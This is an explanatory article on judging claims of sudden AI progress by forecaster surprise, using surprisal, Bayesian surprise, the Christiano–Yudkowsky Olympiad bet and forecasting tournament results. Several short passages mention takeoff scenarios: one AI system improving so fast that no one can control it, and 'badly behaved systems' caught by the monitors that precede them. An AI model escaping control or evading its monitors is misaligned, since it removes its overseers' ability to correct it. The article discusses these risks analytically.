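# Forecaster surprise as a measure of sudden jumps in AI progress

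## What a claim of a sudden jump is measured against

Someone who says that artificial intelligence (AI) "suddenly became able to write software" is making a comparison without stating it. They may mean that the ability arrived faster than the past record would suggest, or faster than somebody expected. Researchers call a change in a measure of progress a discontinuity when it is much larger than a stated baseline would suggest, but they disagree about what the baseline should be. If the baseline is a forecast that someone recorded beforehand, the relevant quantity is forecaster surprise, which is how improbable the outcome was under that forecast. A discontinuity measured against the past record may not have surprised anyone.

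Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made a claim of this kind in February 2026. He wrote in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that coding agents, AI programs that carry out long programming tasks on their own, "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy had been a sceptic as late as October, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, so he was partly measuring the change against his own low expectations. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change a month earlier, to new models from the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and quotes Willison's view that the models "get incrementally better" until they cross an unseen line and can handle much harder problems. If that is right, the models may have improved at their usual pace while the range of jobs worth giving them widened abruptly.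 Some of the suddenness may also reflect when programmers tried the new models, since Fowler mentions that the Christmas break gave busy people time to do so.

Other claims compare a new model only with an earlier one. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) described its model Claude Mythos Preview as showing "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over the company's previous best model. Judging whether that gap was larger than usual requires a longer series of scores or a forecast.

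### The vocabulary of forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises from four competitions, and a system's score is the share it solves. A benchmark is called saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with its rival GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and saturates less easily.

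A probability forecast is its author's estimate of how likely an outcome is. It is a single number for a yes-or-no question and a distribution for a question about a date or quantity. Forecasters usually summarise a distribution by its median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and by other quantiles, such as the 25% quantile, which the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. In Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), forecasters at one time put the median at August 2030, the 25% quantile at March 2026 and the 75% quantile at February 2040. An arrival in 2027 would have come about three years before the median but within the middle half of the distribution, so someone who held that forecast would have had little reason to be astonished.

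Metaculus is a prediction platform, a website where thousands of people record probabilities and revise them as news comes in. It combines their forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that takes account of when people forecast. A second aggregate, the "Metaculus Prediction", gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for human biases. Every question has resolution criteria, written rules that decide its answer.

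In a forecasting tournament, a group of people answer a set of such questions, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI from Metaculus. Their forecast horizons, meaning the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, ran from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) counted 69 that had an unambiguous answer by June 2023. Some tournaments recruit superforecasters, people with high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Others add domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record.

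An expert survey collects specialists' opinions, usually without scoring them afterwards. *Forecasting AI Progress* argues that researchers' beliefs are a useful substitute where AI progress is hard to quantify. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI experts about 32 milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they asked for the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and for the chance that AI would reach it by 2026 or 2036.

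### Gradual or abrupt arrival

The interest in jumps comes from a dispute over whether very powerful AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea into a scenario in which one system improves so quickly that no one else can control it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that no single project was likely to get so far ahead, though he thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. Later participants, among them Paul Christiano, looked for cleaner tests. Christiano proposed one based on how quickly world output doubles.

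Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden affects how to make AI safe. Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, argued that if progress is gradual, people can deal with badly behaved systems as they appear, because each new system is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those that monitor it. If one system suddenly gains exceptional ability, its designers have to get its values right the first time.

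Barnett defined continuous takeoff as development that stays close to "what we would have expected" from extending the earlier record of progress. This definition combines an extrapolation, which anyone can repeat on the same data, with a person's expectation. The two agree only if "we" expect past trends to continue. Barnett restates the definition as the absence of any point at which a single project jumps far ahead of all earlier ones. This is a third condition, which one could check by comparing the projects.

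Whether a jump in AI progress counts as sudden depends on whose expectations it is measured against. Even people who rely on trends have to choose a metric, a starting date and a curve, and someone who extrapolated from eighteenth-century technological progress would have expected far too little of the nineteenth century. Other people do not rely on trends. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI systems already do at some minimal level, but that another method is much better for tasks they cannot yet do, and that forecasters who only extrapolate will badly underestimate progress. A reader who accepts this argument will expect departures from the trend rather than be surprised by them.

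Groups of forecasters differ too. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts forecast when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The domain experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. An arrival in 2032 would fall outside the superforecasters' interval but inside the domain experts'. There were only nine domain experts, so recruiting a few different people could have changed their figures substantially.

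### Four things that pass for a jump

People who say that AI has jumped may have any of these in mind:

- Fast progress is a high rate of change, which can be perfectly steady. The evaluation organisation METR first estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts.
- Accelerating progress is a rise in the rate itself. OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.
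- A jump in level is a step above the earlier line. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.
- An unexpected result is an outcome that some forecaster thought unlikely, or expected much later. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, beat a professional player in January 2019, when the Metaculus community still put such a win six months away, according to Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*.

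Speed, acceleration and jumps in level are properties of a data series, although somebody has to choose the series and fit the line. Whether an event is unexpected depends on the forecast it is compared with, so the same event can be unexpected for one person and routine for another. When ChatGPT became popular, journalists called its rise "shocking" and "breathtaking". Asterisk compared the state of AI with the predictions of the experts in the 2016 survey and judged that, on the broadest view, the experts had got the pace about right. The comparison takes a good deal of judgement, because it is often hard to say whether AI has reached a milestone.

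Fast progress is probably the easiest of the four to mistake for a jump. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique for producing artificial images. In 2014 GANs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper improved a little on the last and used more computing power. Someone who saw only the first and last pictures would have called the improvement sudden.

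A jump in level and an acceleration are hard to tell apart at the time, because both begin with one point above the trend line. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines this problem for Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The model scored about 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was roughly five months early. Anthropic also estimated that the trend had steepened 1.86-fold if the break is placed at one earlier model, and 4.28-fold if it is placed at the next. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the old line. This is weak evidence for a single jump in level, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and Anthropic announced it just nine days later.

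By November 2026 the evidence had shifted towards acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There is also a dispute about which companies sped up and when. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best scores across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI, and that Anthropic's own rate doubled only in late 2025. On that account, each company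 sped up once, but plotting only the leading model at each date can easily make the two speedups look like a compounding trend.

None of these figures depends on what anyone expected. The same is true of the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already crossed it. Two weeks after METR published its assessment, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI might arrive within a year. The person quoted in that headline is comparing events with an earlier belief. In the same month, both kinds of statement circulated as evidence that AI had changed pace.

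### A forecasting question about surprise

A question by Tamay on Metaculus shows how easily the meanings merge. It is now titled *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. A copy on the play-money prediction market Manifold is titled *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* Both titles are about surprise, but the background text defines discontinuity as progress "substantially above what would be expected based on extrapolating past progress", wording that comes almost unchanged from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.

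Tamay's question resolves "yes" if the odds of human-machine intelligence parity at least triple within any two-month period, in both the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction. The criteria use no trend line or measure of progress. The odds come from another Metaculus question, Anthony (2016), *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, which concerns a two-hour examination. As Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* sets out, three expert interviewers put identical questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, and choose the questions to favour the students.

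Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). At 60% the odds are 1.5, and tripling them to 4.5 means a rise to 81.8%, which most people would call a sharp change of mind. Near certainty, a much smaller rise triples the odds. In November 2025 the parity forecast stood at 96%, or odds of 24, so a rise of less than three percentage points, to 98.6%, would triple them to 72. Forecasters could make that adjustment just because the date was getting closer and nothing had gone wrong, with every benchmark exactly on trend. Conversely, a large step in an ability that the examination does not test, such as hacking, might leave the parity forecast unchanged.

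The forecasters also largely expect this surprise. Their median answer was 80% in late 2024, with a range of 69% to 90% on the Metaculus page, and traders on Manifold have put it at 76%. A consistent forecaster can predict a change in their own mind only to a limited extent, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster at 60% can therefore give at most a 73% chance (0.60 divided by 0.818) to being at 81.8% or more two months from now. The 80% median is compatible with this limit because the question stays open for years and any two-month period counts, including one that follows a fall in the probability.

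The Metaculus essay that mentions AlphaStar links the word "surprised" to Tamay's question but measures surprise differently, mostly by whether the predicted date of a milestone moved closer. It marks two of nine areas, StarCraft and programming, with an unqualified "yes". The essayist admits that this proxy is extremely simplistic and that nobody set a threshold for surprise in advance.

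## How surprise is measured and what it is evidence of

The Metaculus essayist had no threshold for surprise, and setting one requires a scale. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions from research on the brain and on learning. Two of them matter most for claims about AI progress. Surprisal measures how improbable an outcome was, and Bayesian surprise measures how much it changed an observer's beliefs. A third measure, the quantile at which an outcome falls, comes from how forecasters already summarise their distributions.

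### Surprisal, quantiles and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal, also called Shannon surprise, is −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An outcome with a forecast probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, one at 10% has 3.3 bits and one at 2% has 5.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds a bit. The surprisals of independent events add up, so two independent events forecast at 10% each have a total surprisal of 6.6 bits, the same as one event forecast at 1%.

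Surprisal depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes. Someone who spreads probability evenly over 100 possible benchmark scores gives each of them 1%, and will record 6.6 bits whatever the score is. A reader who saw only that number would think something remarkable had happened. Surprisal also measures only how improbable the forecaster thought the outcome was, and as *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out, an observer can see a very improbable event and learn nothing from it.

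For a date or a quantity, a forecaster can instead measure surprise by the outcome's quantile, which is its position in the forecast distribution. In a 2025 comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, meaning it was faster than about nine-tenths of the outcomes he had allowed for. A quantile shows the direction of the miss, which surprisal does not, and it stays the same whether the forecaster counts in months or years. If the forecast is a normal distribution, the two measures agree on which outcomes are more surprising, because surprisal grows with the square of the distance from the centre. An outcome two standard deviations out has 2.9 bits more surprisal than one at the centre, and an outcome three standard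 deviations out has 6.5 bits more.

The two measures can differ widely for distributions with other shapes. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will come either by 2028, if current methods work, or after 2040, if they don't, and gives each possibility about half the probability. If the milestone comes in 2034, it falls almost exactly on the median, so the quantile indicates no surprise, even though the forecaster had nearly ruled that year out. Quantiles are also of little use for yes-or-no questions, because the outcomes don't lie on a scale.

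Bayesian surprise is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Σ P(M|D) log2 [P(M|D) / P(M)]

Here P(M) is the observer's probability for a hypothesis M before seeing the data D, P(M|D) is the probability afterward, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a trend is continuing and 20% confident that it has broken. The observer then sees a result that had a 10% chance if the trend was continuing and a 60% chance if it had broken. The result's overall probability was 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%, so its surprisal is 2.3 bits. The probability of a break rises to 0.12/0.20 = 60%, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.6 log2(0.6/0.2)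 + 0.4 log2(0.4/0.8), or 0.55 bits. A result with a 2% chance under either hypothesis would have a higher surprisal, 5.6 bits, but it would not change the observer's probabilities, so its Bayesian surprise would be zero.

Itti and Baldi give the example of television static, where every frame of random pixels is extremely improbable, yet viewers soon stop finding it surprising. They also tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of gaze shifts went to parts of the screen with above-average Bayesian surprise. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, some researchers think Bayesian surprise is really "model updating" and keep the word "surprise" for surprisal. The formula also varies, because the divergence is not symmetric and its value depends on which beliefs come first. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the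 earlier beliefs first, which gives 0.48 bits in the example above.

Bayesian surprise is probably the most relevant of the three to whether AI progress has jumped, because it concerns what the observer learned. It is also the hardest to obtain. A forecasting tournament records a probability for each question but not what the forecaster thought of the theories behind it, so nobody can calculate Bayesian surprise from tournament data alone.

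### Why good forecasters are sometimes surprised

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster will therefore sometimes be surprised. If twenty independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If none of several hundred such events happened, the forecaster's probabilities would have been too high.

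One can also calculate how much surprise to expect. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event 10% gets 3.32 bits one time in ten, when it happens, and 0.15 bits the other nine times, which averages 0.47 bits. For a forecast with any number of possible outcomes, the expected surprisal is

H = −Σ p log2(p)

where the sum runs over the outcomes. This quantity is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. One surprising event therefore shows neither that the forecaster made an error nor that progress jumped. What would show an error is a total surprisal, over many questions, well above the total entropy. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of 100 events of a kind that really happens 10% of the time. The entropy of those forecasts adds up to 14 bits, but the surprisal will average 59 bits. About ten of the events will happen, and no single one of them could have exposed the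 mistake.

Neuroscientists design experiments in which an unexpected outcome could be either chance or a sign of a real change. In the study *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, volunteers saw a shape and heard a tone, one of which predicted with 90% accuracy whether they would win or lose money. Five or six times in a session of 60 trials, the experimenters switched which cue mattered. About six outcomes per session would go against the correct cue by chance, roughly as many as there were switches, so a volunteer who took every unexpected outcome for a switch would often have been wrong.

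The opposite problem is a forecaster who is rarely surprised, which may only mean that their forecasts rule out very little. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a surprisal of exactly 1 bit each time. On numerical questions, a wide distribution has the same effect. For example, two forecasters might give bell-shaped forecasts of a benchmark score, both centred on 50, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 points. A score of 65 would be at the 99.9th percentile of the narrow forecast but only the 77th percentile of the wide one. A score of 50 would be the median of both, but its surprisal would be 3.6 bits under the narrow forecast and 5.6 bits under the wide one (with scores rounded to whole points). Counting only dramatic misses therefore rewards vague forecasts, which total surprisal penalises.

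Such lists also leave out the unlikely events that did not happen. If well-calibrated forecasters give a 2% chance to each of 500 events, about ten will happen. Someone who later looks only at those ten may conclude that the forecasters are bad at their job or that the technology keeps jumping ahead. The choice of question can also introduce selection bias before the event. Christiano thinks this happened in his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who picked the claim on which they differed most.

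Memory also distorts the record. Because of hindsight bias, people tend to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than they did before, and to misremember their own estimates accordingly. If a forecaster gave an event 10% and later remembers saying 40%, the surprisal drops from 3.3 bits to 1.3. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, one commentator said the headline result "was obviously going to happen", although prediction markets had implied it was unlikely. The commentator may well have expected it, but without a dated probability there is no way to tell foresight from hindsight. Another commentator, Mikhail Samin, could point to a 2023 bet at more than 70% that AI would win gold by 2027. Claims of astonishment from people who never made a forecast are just as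 impossible to check, so only forecasts recorded before the event can count.

Measured surprise also depends on which of a forecaster's estimates is used. Christiano's snap judgement in 2021 was that AI could not win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He raised his estimate a great deal within the same week, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, although no AI system had improved in the meantime. He suspects that people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines. If he had recorded only his first estimate, a later reader would have counted his misjudgement of the contest as a sign of rapid AI progress.

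### From a surprise to a jump

People who infer a discontinuity from a surprise seem to reason as follows:

1. The forecaster thought the event improbable.
2. The forecaster was competent.
3. The event happened.
4. Therefore progress jumped.

An event that surprises forecasters is strong evidence of a jump in AI progress only if the event was much more likely with a jump than without one. Surprise alone is not enough, because competent forecasters regularly see improbable events happen. Modirshanechi and colleagues make the same point about detecting abrupt changes in general. They use a ratio called the Bayes factor surprise, which is the probability of the observation if a change has occurred, divided by its probability if none has. An event that is equally improbable either way has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a change.

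In an invented example, a milestone has a 6% chance of arriving by some deadline if progress stays on trend and an 80% chance if progress jumps. A forecaster who gives a jump a 5% chance will give the milestone a 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 9.7% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it does arrive by then, that is substantial evidence of a jump, because arrival is 80/6, or about 13, times as likely with a jump as without one. But jumps were unlikely to begin with, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.040/0.097 = 41% that one has occurred. Even when the forecaster has made no mistake, ordinary progress at the fast end of its range is still the more likely explanation.

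A forecaster who ignored the possibility of a jump would have said 6% and recorded 4.1 bits of surprise instead of 3.4. Ignoring jumps may be common. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not seem to allow for abrupt changes when predicting the next observation, though they did so when interpreting it afterwards. Surprise at a jump therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster expected jumps, and is lowest among those who did.

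The calculation so far has assumed that the forecaster is competent. In practice, there are at least four explanations for the surprise other than a jump. The forecaster may have been badly calibrated. They may not have known the trend, in which case a simple extrapolation would have predicted the event. Developers may have had private results that made the event likely. Or the question may have had odd resolution criteria, so that it resolved "yes" for something less impressive than its title suggested. The table divides the 95% chance of no jump among these possibilities.

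| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of the event | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress jumped | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 19% |
| No jump, sound forecast, chance | 65% | 6% | 3.9% | 19% |
| No jump, badly calibrated forecaster | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 14% |
| No jump, forecaster did not know the trend | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 24% |
| No jump, developers had private results | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 14% |
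| No jump, odd resolution criteria | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 10% |

The products add up to 20.9%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The surprise raises the probability of a jump from 5% to 19%, but the odds are still about four to one against it. The result depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who started with a 50% probability of a jump, and kept the other explanations in the same proportions, would end up at about 82%. Much of the disagreement about what the surprise shows therefore comes from disagreement about how common jumps are.

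Most of these explanations can be checked. A forecaster's record on other questions is evidence about calibration, and anyone with the data can plot the trend line. Private results are harder to rule out. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that people at leading laboratories usually know the state of the art months before anyone else, so an outsider's forecast may fit the public evidence and still be out of date. Brown added that the Olympiad result also surprised many researchers at OpenAI, which makes private information a weaker explanation in that case.

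The Olympiad also shows how chance and resolution criteria can produce a success without a jump. Its organisers set new problems every year, and some years suit machines better than others. Christiano had thought AI might manage geometry and certain standard kinds of algebra problem, which he estimated would be enough for a gold medal in 10–20% of years. A system whose ability stayed constant could therefore fail for several years and then win gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems behind the 2025 result were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

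### The Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts

The same arithmetic applies to choosing between two theories of AI progress. An event helps decide between them only if their supporters gave it different probabilities. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether powerful AI would arrive abruptly, and Yudkowsky said he expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world suddenly ended. Years of ordinary economic growth are therefore no evidence against his view, even though they look like support for gradual change.

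Christiano and Yudkowsky took some effort to find a question on which they differed and which would have an answer soon. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the one they found. It was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public proposal for such an AI. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Christiano summarised the positions as a probability below 8% for himself and above 16% for Yudkowsky. He added in a comment that, after emailing Yudkowsky, he was treating Yudkowsky's probability as 16% rather than above 16%.

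Gold was thus twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. A ratio of two is one bit of evidence, since log2(2) = 1, and it would move an observer who had thought the two equally credible to odds of two to one, or 67%, in Yudkowsky's favour. Both men had thought gold improbable, with a surprisal of 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky, but only the difference is evidence for one over the other. If Yudkowsky had also said 8%, both would have been surprised by 3.6 bits and the result would have favoured neither. A failure to win gold would have been much weaker evidence, favouring Christiano by a ratio of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit.

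The strength of the evidence also depends on how the question was worded. Yudkowsky had said he stood by more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest. Christiano later wrote that he would probably have said 10% if developers had been free to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against 16%, that gives a ratio of 1.6, or 0.68 bits instead of 1, so about a third of the evidence depended on a detail of timing that the two had never settled. Christiano confirmed that an AI did win gold.

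Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his mind, which forecasters seldom do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt arrival, from 30% to perhaps 50%. In odds, the first rises from 1:3 to 2:3, a factor of two, and the second from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. These are modest changes for an event he had given less than one chance in twelve. To be consistent, he would also have had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff slightly, to about 28%, if no AI won.

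The second of them is slightly at odds with the rest of his post. Christiano also wrote that the result would be little evidence about whether extrapolating trends works, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He thought it would also be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. If so, a gold medal could surprise him a lot without counting against his general view that progress is gradual where many people are working hard.

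One commenter objected that even a factor of two was far too strong, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. His low figure rested mostly on a hunch that the hardest Olympiad problems would be too hard for AI. He had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests, and the systems that won gold in 2025 did fail on it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for that event, so nobody can work out how much credit Christiano should get.

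## What forecasting tournaments recorded, and how it differed by forecaster

Christiano and Yudkowsky were two people answering one question, whereas the organisers of a tournament can compare how much the same events surprised different kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute made this comparison with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

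### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the risks in question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which the organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped revising their answers on 31 October 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

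By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Three of these concerned the AI benchmarks MATH (problems from high-school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The table adds the surprisal in bits.

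| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Total, before rounding | 15.0 bits | 9.0 bits |

The experts gave each of the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, averaging 24.6% against 9.7%. Using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' removes 6 of the 15 bits of surprise, although the AI systems and their scores are the same.

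The experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold is close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The superforecasters' figure was about a quarter of that, even though they forecast later in 2022 and had seen AI scores on MATH rise steeply that June.

### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but both numbers overstate the surprise.

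One reason is that such a product is small even when nothing unusual happens. The institute's figures are presumably the chance of a result at least as good, or as early, as the actual one. Four results exactly on the median would then have a probability of 50% each, and their product would be 1 in 16. If a forecaster is calibrated, each of these probabilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average surprisal is 1.44 bits per question, or 5.8 bits for four. For four independent questions, the chance that a calibrated forecaster gets a product of P or less is

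P × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = −ln P

This comes to about 1 in 130 for the superforecasters and 1 in 8 for the experts. By this test, the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low, while the experts' results could easily be due to bad luck.

The four questions are also not independent, because better language models raise scores on all three benchmarks and probably help with Olympiad problems too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to rapid progress in language models. Each of the four results has a 70% chance with rapid progress and a 3% chance without it. Each result then has an overall probability of 9.7%, the same as the superforecasters' average. Treating the results as independent would put the probability of all four at about 1 in 11,000, but the forecaster's probability is 0.1 × 0.7^4, or 2.4%, which is about 1 in 42. Most of the surprise comes from progress being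 rapid.

The group figures also don't show how likely any one forecaster thought it was that all four results would happen. If a tenth of a group says 60% and the rest say 2%, the average is 7.8%, which no member believes. The members who said 60% may have expected all four results, and the others none of them. To find out, the organisers would have had to ask each person for the probability of all four happening together. A consistent forecaster's answer could not exceed their probability for the least likely result, so someone who gave Olympiad gold 2.3% could have given all four at most 2.3%.

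### Forecasters and simple trend lines

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

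This matters more than the gap between the groups when surprise is used to measure discontinuity. If extending a trend line predicts at least as well as trained forecasters do, an outcome that surprises them may still be close to that line.

The comparison does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results, because most of the 38 questions it covers were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmarks changed quickly, so a rule that predicted no change would have done badly on them. Extrapolation might have done better, but Christiano had noted that there was almost no trend to extend for Olympiad gold.

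The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less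 accurate for climate technology.

### Earlier contests

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had run a contest on two of the same benchmarks a year before the XPT. According to *Language models surprised us*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted in mid-2021 that the top MMLU score would rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. For MATH, they predicted about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the top score was 50%.

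The MATH result came from a single system, Minerva, whose developers published it on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The previous published record was about 7%, although Minerva's developers mention an unpublished result of around 20%. The published scores did jump, but the size of the surprise depended on the publication date. If the result had been published two days later, the same forecasters would have been somewhat too optimistic.

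Steinhardt's expertise did not make his expectations more accurate in 2021. The Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores to reach 52% by 2025, and he doubted that even the top of his range would have included 50%. He had the impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. His forecasts the following year were much better. The actual scores for mid-2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

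According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year of these contests, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence for this is thin, since two outcomes near the middle of one researcher's distributions cannot establish calibration. Steinhardt also cites the XPT experts' forecasts for MATH and MMLU, but these are already in the table above, so they are not separate support.

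Benchmark questions alone also give a one-sided picture of what surprised forecasters. In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, Prieto found no bias when he pooled all the questions, because the outcomes were spread evenly across the forecast distributions. When he separated the questions by subject, forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

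Prieto doubts that the other questions all measure AI progress. Some were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over six months, which may depend on conference dates. Errors on those questions are therefore weaker evidence that AI progress fell short of expectations. The crowd was also not very accurate, since about 30% of its final forecasts did no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range.

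### The AI Digest survey for 2025

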